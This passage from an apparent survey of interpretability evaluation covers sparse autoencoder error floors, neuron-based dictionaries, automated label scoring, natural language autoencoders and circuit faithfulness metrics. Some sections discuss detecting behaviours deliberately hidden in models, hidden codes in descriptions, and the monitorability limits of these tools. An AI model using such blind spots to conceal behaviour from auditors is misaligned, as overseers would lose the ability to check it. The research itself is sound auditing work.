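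A weighted sum of the numbers in the original activation accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variance in the size of the SAE's error. Weighted sums used to predict the error itself, meaning how far off each number in the reconstruction would be and in which direction, accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance. Large SAEs mostly had trouble with the same tokens as small ones, so a small SAE's errors are a fairly good guide to where a much larger one will do badly.

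If the errors were unrelated to the activation, no such formula would work. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn large, regular parts of the activations. These parts might be features missing from the dictionary that a larger dictionary would pick up.

The remainder that no weighted sum can predict is more worrying. To measure it, Engels and colleagues added the predicted error back to the reconstruction and computed the FVU again:

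nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx),

where Bx is the predicted error and R² is the fraction of the variance in x that the sum accounts for. For example, suppose a small SAE has an FVU of 20% and the formula predicts half of its error. The nonlinear part is then 10%. A larger SAE might have an FVU of 14%, of which the formula predicts 4 points, so the nonlinear part is still 10%. The larger dictionary has reduced only the part of the error that was predictable.

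Engels and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the two middle layers they studied most closely, one in each Gemma model. The nonlinear part stayed about the same as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, as long as the number of features in use at a time stayed fixed. If the trend continues, a larger dictionary cannot bring the FVU of such an SAE below this level. The curve they fitted to the total error levelled off even higher, which suggests that some of the predictable error would also remain.

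The floor may exist because part of each activation is not made of sparse features. Gao and colleagues speculated that this part might have a denser structure, something like random noise. When Engels and colleagues inserted the two parts of the error into the model separately, each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. The model's predictions therefore depend on the nonlinear part too, so a complete explanation would have to include it even if it resembles noise. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part alone reconstructed it less well than SAEs trained on the predictable part, and their features were harder to interpret.

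The floor applies to one kind of explanation, and other methods may get below it. Engels and colleagues tried choosing the features for each activation with a slower, more careful search, which reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. They got a larger reduction by also using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the network. Allowing more features at a time can also help, but it makes the description of each activation longer. The study supports the claim that this design, with 60 features at a time, leaves at least a certain share unexplained, but not the stronger claim that no method could explain that share.

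### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unsuitable for explaining a network's activity. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP, a type of block in a language model that works much like the hidden layer of the lender's network. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs that appear to have nothing in common. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping groups of neurons. An SAE is supposed to separate these concepts. In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

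Neurons already form a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron multiplies a fixed vector, or list of numbers, by its activation and adds the result to the running total that the layers pass on. In the lender's network, unit A adds 0.6 to the score and unit B adds 0, which together give the exact score. Likewise, keeping all the neurons in an MLP with thousands of them reconstructs the block's output with an FVU of 0.

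The objection was that an exact description with thousands of active parts is no easier to follow than the original activation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a behaviour needs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents", and checked whether it gave "are" a higher probability than "is". They then kept only the neurons or SAE features that seemed most important and replaced the rest with their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the behaviour almost perfectly, and neurons did about as well as the same number of SAE features.

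Two changes in method account for the difference from earlier results. Previous comparisons used an MLP's outputs, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the necessary set about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each unit's importance closed the remaining gap. The comparison also somewhat favoured the SAEs, because Arora and colleagues counted the reconstruction error as a unit whenever it was important enough. An SAE could therefore get a good score partly from something that nobody had explained. However, choosing between "is" and "are" is an easy task, and the results don't show how well such a set of units, or circuit, accounts for more complicated behaviour.

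Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder also uses a few features from a large dictionary, but it reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it replaces the computation instead of copying a single activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the effect on the model's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

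KL = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the probability that the original model gives to a token, q is the probability with the replacement in place, and the sum covers all tokens. The KL divergence is 0 only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. It can reveal changes that the loss hides. For example, if a model gives the correct token 60% on one sentence and 20% on another, and the replacement does the reverse, the average loss is the same but the KL divergence is not 0.

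In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons in an MLP gave very poor results at first, with an FVU above 100%. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear correction to the output. With this correction, the neurons beat the transcoders on KL divergence, but their FVU was still much higher. Additional corrections lowered the FVU without improving the KL divergence. Which method leaves less unexplained therefore depends on whether they are compared by FVU or by their effect on predictions. Part of the neurons' advantage may come from the correction, since they trained it partly to reduce the KL divergence. But the result shows that some of the variance that transcoders explain makes little difference to what the model predicts.

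Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were near-copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were much rarer in early layers. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next, so they may reflect chance differences in training rather than the model itself.

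Transcoders still had advantages for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detected particular two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated neurons almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when researchers looked only at the strongest activations, but became harder to interpret when weaker ones were included.

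### Whether a neuron has one meaning

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata, makes the strongest claim for neurons. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped establish the older view. The essay describes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

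Cammarata argues that most neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and extended it to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The best-known polysemantic neuron, from an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both share.

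In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous standard. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, tools and standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model with the 1.7% figure, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the increase, though a change in what counts as interpretable could explain some of it.

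Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such decisions. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An analyst who looks only at strong activations will find one meaning, but may find several after including the weak ones. The analyst also has to decide whether "ships and the technology of their time" counts as one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

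In November 2026, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for text about the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

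That figure does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the two measure different things. Cammarata classifies whole neuron poles by the range of things they do, whereas Shone and Dunlap classify individual occasions by what the neuron adds. A neuron could respond to a confusing variety of inputs and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test every time. Both studies found that neurons are much less jumbled than most researchers believed in 2023.

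### An exact reconstruction still needs explaining

A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) may only mean that the researcher has chosen a dictionary that leaves nothing out, although a high FVU can show that an explanation is incomplete. For example, if everyone accepted neurons as the right units, researchers could reduce the FVU for an MLP's output to 0 by keeping all the neurons, without examining any of them.

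A fuller measure would also count how much of the reconstruction people understand. For example, suppose that an SAE reproduces 80% of an MLP's output, and that people can explain features responsible for three quarters of that, or 60% of the total. Suppose also that people can explain neurons responsible for 60% of the same output. The FVU is 20% for the SAE and 0% for the neurons, but people understand the same amount in both cases. (This assumes that the contributions simply add up, which is not quite true of variance.)

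Tigges and colleagues provide some evidence of the size of this second gap for neurons. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested whether another model could use it to imitate the neuron's strong activations. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and the imitation repaired 73% of the maximum damage that any imitation could have repaired in the test. The neurons had no reconstruction error, but the descriptions still missed more than a quarter of that effect.

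Neurons also cover only part of the network. The attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier tokens, have no neurons of this kind, so they could remain unexplained even if the FVU for the MLPs were 0. A good description of each neuron also doesn't guarantee a good description of what they do together. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that the picture is complete. A neuron for pointed objects could have a harmless meaning by itself but take part in something dangerous when active with another neuron.

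An incomplete explanation can still be useful. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to find behaviours that developers had deliberately hidden in a model. The neurons were better detectors than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Finding a hidden behaviour is important however much of the model remains unexplained. If an auditor finds nothing, a hidden behaviour could still be in the part that the dictionary misses or in a neuron whose description is wrong.

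## Scoring explanations written in ordinary language

Features and neurons only help people who know what each one responds to. A large dictionary has too many entries for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. Newer methods skip the dictionary and have a model describe a whole activation in ordinary text. In both cases, researchers need a score that separates good descriptions from bad ones.

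### Labels for single features

The usual score comes from a guessing game that OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) works roughly as follows:

1. Record how strongly a feature responds to each token in many passages, on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the passages with the strongest responses, and have it write a label, such as "names of rivers".
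3. Give a second model the label and ten other passages, half with strong responses and half chosen at random, and have it guess the response to each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the guesses and the real responses, which is the label's score.

A test called detection takes less compute and only checks whether the label can be used to predict which passages activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that detection is easier to pass, because the label doesn't have to identify the right token. Another test, fuzzing, involves marking some tokens in a passage and checking whether the label fits them.

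A wrong label can get a high score if it is close enough to the right one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a feature for "don't stop" with the label "stop". Few random passages contain either phrase, so the label usually predicts the feature's responses correctly.

Like the FVU, label scores are weak evidence of what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that labels often scored about as well for models with random weights as for trained ones. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, so it can have features that respond to a single word, and these are easy to label.

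Comparisons between papers are unreliable too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used the guessing game to score labels for a small language model. The random choice of example passages accounted for 59% of the variance in the scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests and found that answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the label, did better than the language models that had read it.

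### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation at once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and works as follows:

1. Researchers run the original model on a text and record one activation.
2. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short snippets about it.
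3. The reconstructor reads only those snippets and produces a list of numbers as long as the activation.
4. The researchers compute the squared error between the two lists, as they would for an SAE.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is one minus the FVU.

Training has two stages because an ordinary language model has never received an activation in place of a word and at first responds with nonsense. In the first stage, the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads short texts and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the point where each text ends. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. After this stage, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

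The second stage uses reinforcement learning and needs no more descriptions from Claude. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes those with below-average errors more likely. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the average is 0.5, so the first two become more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor keeps learning to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

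The squared error can be small even when the text is false or unreadable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start from readable descriptions and penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

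### Evidence that the text carries information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions revealed facts that the activations were likely to contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five tests rose during training, although one rose only from 83% to 86%. They acknowledge that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

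That is a serious limitation if the aim is to learn about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied earlier methods of turning activations into text. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, the best method answered 64% correctly for a Llama model, the same score the Llama model got by reading the question itself. The paper also found that verbalizers often supplied facts from their own knowledge that the original model did not have.

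Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed a test that is harder to pass in this way. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess facts such as the native language of the writer of an English essay. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model did not give when asked directly, though the verbalizer may have worked out some of it itself.

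The edited rhyme is a more direct test, because it changes the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended with "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was already planning its next rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the difference, Δ, to the model's real activation:

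h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where h is the real activation and α sets the strength of the change. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" roughly half of the time, sometimes in rather odd sentences.

The edit may just have made the model more likely to write any word related to mice. A second experiment makes this kind of explanation less likely. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit mentioned no particular number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation affects the choice but argue that the experiment leaves open whether the activation represents a belief about rewards, the wording of the instructions or something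 else.

### True themes and invented details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the description of a text about Korean historical records identified the subject correctly but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details.

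Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading the descriptions for their themes and checking important findings in other ways. These patterns were found in claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about the model's reasoning may be more or less accurate than these.

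Deleting a true claim raised the reconstructor's error more on average than deleting a false one, so the reconstructor could in principle help to identify false claims. But the difference was too noisy to test any single claim reliably. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same as training continued and reconstruction improved.

### Accurate reconstruction from false statements

A summer 2026 experiment tested how much the descriptions depend on the warm start. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's published code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. The control, which had an ordinary warm start, reached an FVE of 0.70.

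In one version, every description in the warm start ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed". Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 rounds. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into all its descriptions. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned the city. Descriptions have a length limit, so text that doesn't help reconstruction takes space from other text.

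False statements about the text were much harder to remove. For this version, the researchers told Claude to write descriptions that were related to the text but entirely false. For example, Claude described an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art as a text about a craft from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, the reconstructor had an FVE of only 0.33 with these descriptions, compared with 0.61 for the control. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to 0.68 and 0.70 respectively, closing almost the whole gap.

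The descriptions from the false start hardly became more truthful during training. The researchers took descriptions of 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 split them into claims and judge whether each claim was plausible, meaning true of the text. The share of plausible claims rose from 0.08% to 0.7% with the false start, while it fell from 21% to 7.6% in the control.

The researchers suggest two reasons why false descriptions can work so well:

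- **A few true words may be enough.** Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it invented everything else. When the researchers kept only the final paragraph of each ordinary description, which is about the last token, the NLA still reached an FVE of 0.67. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with Qwen3-8B. A reconstructor that read just the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, had an FVE of 0.64.
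- **The false claims may follow a pattern.** Suppose a verbalizer describes every text about dogs as a text about cats, and every text about cats as a text about dogs. The reconstructor can learn to swap them back, so the FVE is the same as it would be with true descriptions. A person who doesn't know about the swap would be wrong every time.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and little training data, so it doesn't show how often descriptions of larger models are false. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made many more true claims than the control did, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The two figures come from different models, but they are consistent with what the false start showed. A high FVE means the text carries information the reconstructor can use, but what the text tells a person may still be false.

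### Small differences between activations

An FVE of 0.7 on ordinary web text may also come mostly from broad differences, such as whether a text is a recipe or a news report. Researchers ran the published NLAs for a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model on about 900 competition maths problems. For Qwen, the FVE was below 0, meaning that the reconstruction was less accurate than guessing the average activation for these problems. When they varied only one number in a single problem, the price of a can of soup, the FVE was below 0 for all three models. The average is a much better guess when all the inputs are alike, which is also when a reader would need the details.

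*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes a similar method that Slava Chalnev developed independently. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but they were a poor guide to the answers to simple sums. When the answer had two digits, the first digit appeared in the description 52% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the activations identified that digit every time, so the descriptions were often leaving out information that the activations contained.

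*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether reconstruction can distinguish a description from a copy with one false claim. It used a published natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and scored each description by how close its reconstruction came to the real activation. The original description scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies containing one false claim, where chance is 50%. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval ran from 47% to 73%, so even this small advantage may be due to luck. The reconstruction was typically about 22 degrees away from the real activation, and changing one token moved it by only 1.6 degrees.

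### Rewarding true claims

One remedy is to reward the verbalizer for true claims about the text and penalise it for false ones. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 do this for 50 extra rounds at the end of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text announcing a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one rewarded for accuracy throughout training described an academic event at what was "likely" a university.

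More training of the usual kind does not reliably fix this either. After the first 100 rounds, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem.

Rewarding true claims about the text also leaves claims about what an activation *does* unchecked. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case the second could be false without affecting the FVE. They propose testing such claims by editing the description and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, as in the rhyme experiment.

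*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions help to predict the effects of changes to a prompt, which is close to Beisbart's strict standard of understanding. In one case, Gemma misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the inputs "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether changes like this would affect a model's behaviour. It did no better with NLA descriptions than with the conversation alone, and SAE features didn't help either. The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that mattered, but they explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

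## How much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for

A description of a feature or an activation covers one point in a model's computation. To explain a whole behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence, researchers also have to find which parts of the model produce it and how those parts work together. The parts and connections they identify are called a circuit. Researchers can then measure how much of the behaviour the circuit produces by itself.

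### How researchers score a circuit

The parts can be neurons, SAE features or larger units such as attention heads. An attention block contains several heads, and each head copies information from some of the earlier tokens to the current one. To score a circuit, researchers usually take four steps:

1. Choose a task and a number that shows how well the model does it.
2. Run the whole model on many inputs and record its average score, F(M).
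3. Run it again, but ablate every part outside the circuit by replacing its output with a reference value. This gives the circuit's score, F(C).
4. Ablate every part, including those in the circuit. This gives the baseline, F(∅).

The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's score above the baseline that the circuit reproduces, or (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)). If the model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.3 and the baseline 0.5, the circuit accounts for 2.8 of 3.5 points, or 80%.

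Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. To test whether it is necessary, researchers do the reverse. They replace the circuit's outputs and leave everything else alone. Arora and colleagues compute how much of the behaviour remains as

remaining share = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

where M∖C is the model without the circuit. If the model still scores 1.2 in the example, 20% of the behaviour remains. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 100% and leave 0%.

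A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it. If a model has two separate routes to the same answer and either works alone, a circuit that contains only one of them has a faithfulness of 100%, but removing that circuit leaves 100% of the behaviour intact. A researcher who checked only faithfulness would miss the other route.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

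The best-known early example is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measures performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other.

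They worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal that one head sends to the output with its signal from a sentence with different names, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. Then they looked for the heads that influence the important ones, and so on. This led to a circuit of 26 heads, whose main groups carry out three steps:

- Some heads detect the name that appears twice, which is "John" in the example.
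- Others steer later heads away from that name.
- The name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Wang and colleagues used each head's average output over sentences with the same grammar but three different names as its reference value. Because no name is repeated in these sentences, the averages carry no information about which name is right. Using zeros instead gave noisier results. When averages replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit, the logit difference was about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's. This percentage is measured from a baseline of 0, where the two names are equally probable.

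The 87% that the heads account for depends heavily on the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left running throughout and did not explain. The model cannot do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

### Completeness and minimality

When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over. The model therefore had something like the second route in the example above, which a test of faithfulness could not have revealed.

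They proposed a stricter test, completeness. For every subset K of the circuit's heads,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. In other words, a circuit and the full model should still behave alike after losing the same heads. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tried random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets from a step-by-step search for the worst case. The random subsets and whole groups gave small differences. The search found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. (It is a coincidence that this matches the circuit's faithfulness.)

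Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But it failed even the easier completeness tests, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the poorer explanation.

A circuit should also be small, because the whole model trivially has a faithfulness of 100%. Under the minimality criterion, every head v in the circuit must have some subset K of the other heads for which

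|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. This means that v makes a clear difference once K is gone. The subset matters when there are backups, since a part of one route may do nothing noticeable until the other route is gone. Every head in the circuit passed, although the smallest effect was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Other published circuits contain connections they don't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six circuits and found that removing 20% of the connections from two of them barely changed how well they approximated the model. Whether a circuit passes a minimality test, which checks for unnecessary parts, also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* points out that a circuit can fail when the parts are large and pass when they are split into smaller ones, even though smaller parts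 should make it easier to find something to remove.

Researchers can also test a circuit by using it to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit in GPT-2 small relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. Still, Beisbart's notion of understanding includes predicting how a change to the input will affect the output, and faithfulness does not measure this.

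### Testing what the parts do

Faithfulness shows whether a researcher has found the right parts, but the researcher could still be wrong about what those parts do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method that also tests this, by swapping activations that would be interchangeable if the researcher's hypothesis about a part were correct.

Suppose a small model judges whether the brackets in a sequence are balanced, and a researcher thinks that one part of it only checks whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. If so, the part does the same job on "(())" as on "()()", and swapping its activations between them should do no harm. The researcher tests the whole hypothesis as follows:

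1. For each part of the model, list which inputs the hypothesis treats as equivalent.
2. Run the model, but replace each part's activation with its activation on a randomly chosen equivalent input. If a part has no role in the hypothesis, any input will do.
3. Measure how much of the model's performance remains.

If the model is right 98% of the time normally, 50% of the time with completely random swaps, and 86% of the time with the swaps that the hypothesis allows, then the hypothesis accounts for 36 of the 48 percentage points lost to random swaps, or 75%.

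A low score shows that a hypothesis is incomplete or wrong, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is right, because vague hypotheses allow fewer swaps. The hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters, for example, allows no swaps and scores 100%. Redwood Research applied the method to a bracket classifier and to a small language model's ability to continue patterns from earlier in a text. In both cases, the tests helped the researchers refine their explanations.

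### A shared benchmark

For several years, researchers tested their methods on different tasks and models, which made the results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. Researchers test the second kind by changing the supposed variable and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

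A circuit-finding method has to produce circuits of several sizes or rank all the parts by importance. Its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which rewards methods that capture the important parts in small circuits. For example, one method might reach 90% faithfulness with a twentieth of the connections while another needs half of them, a difference that would be missed by comparing them only at half size.

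Attribution methods and mask optimisation found the best circuits. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate how much replacing each part would change the output, while mask optimisation learns which parts to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition on the benchmark. For locating variables, Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were no better than neurons, and that the best method learned from labelled examples.

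### How the replacement values change the score

A benchmark makes comparisons fairer, but the score still depends on what researchers substitute for the parts outside the circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored several circuits for the indirect-object task, including three from automatic methods. They used three kinds of replacement: averages, activations from another prompt, and constants trained to keep the output close to the model's.

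| Circuit | Averages | Another prompt | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 95.6% | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| ACDC, which removes connections one by one | 116.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% |
| EAP-IG, an attribution method | 98.7% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Edge Pruning, a form of mask optimisation | 148.6% | 100.2% | 97.1% |

The original 26 heads leave between 4% and 36% unexplained, depending on the replacement. They look better than the ACDC circuit when the replacement is an average, and much worse when it is activations from another prompt. A score above 100% means the circuit separates the two names more strongly than the model does, which can happen when the circuit leaves out heads that push against the right answer. A score of 148.6% is therefore a worse match than 98.7%.

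The 95.6% is also higher than the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same heads. Both papers used averages, but they used different prompts and baselines. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers also report the replacement values, the prompts and the baseline.

### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

Average scores can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce a model's mistakes when those mistakes are rare. On 100,000 indirect-object prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name only 884 times. With activations outside the circuit replaced by their averages, the original circuit agreed with the model on about 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. They agreed on about 98.8% of prompts overall, whereas a program that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% and reproduce none of its mistakes.

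Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the model's correct answers and on its errors, counting an error as reproduced only if the circuit gave the same wrong answer. On the indirect-object task, the original circuit and those found by the three automatic methods reproduced 97.3–99.5% of correct answers but only 11.4–41.7% of errors, even though the automatic methods were designed to match the model's probabilities, including on prompts where it was wrong.

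The errors that the original circuit failed to reproduce depended largely on heads outside it. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to restore and added 63, each at a particular position in the sentence. The model made 225 errors on 26,000 new prompts, and the share that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, a gain of 137 errors. Agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points, a loss of 106 answers.

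They also checked two simpler explanations. Adding a similar number of random heads raised the figure to between 17% and 41%. Shifting all the scores towards the wrong name raised it to 20%, with the same loss on correct answers. The result therefore depended on which heads were used.

Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the restored heads had read from an object word, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". This corrected the name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The three-step explanation of the circuit covers only finding and removing a repeated name, so it leaves out the object. It is a reasonable account of how the model succeeds, but someone trying to fix the model's mistakes would also need to know how the object affects the answer.

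The gap varied more on other tasks. On a set of difficult science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in one of Google's Gemma models reproduced 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, so they were common enough to affect the search. But a wrong answer often scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, so a small disturbance can change it. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins, some of the gaps on science questions shrank or disappeared, but the gaps on the indirect-object task remained.

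### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, it matters whether the better circuit gets the higher score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's probabilities matched the model's, using the KL divergence. On new prompts, they measured each circuit's behaviour, Q, which for most tasks was how often it gave the same answer as the model, right or wrong. Faithfulness misranks a pair when

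Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B),

where B is the circuit that behaves more like the model and W is the other one.

One study ran four automatic methods on tasks such as completing acronyms. When activations were replaced with those from other prompts, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The loss was usually small, averaging about one or two percentage points of Q.

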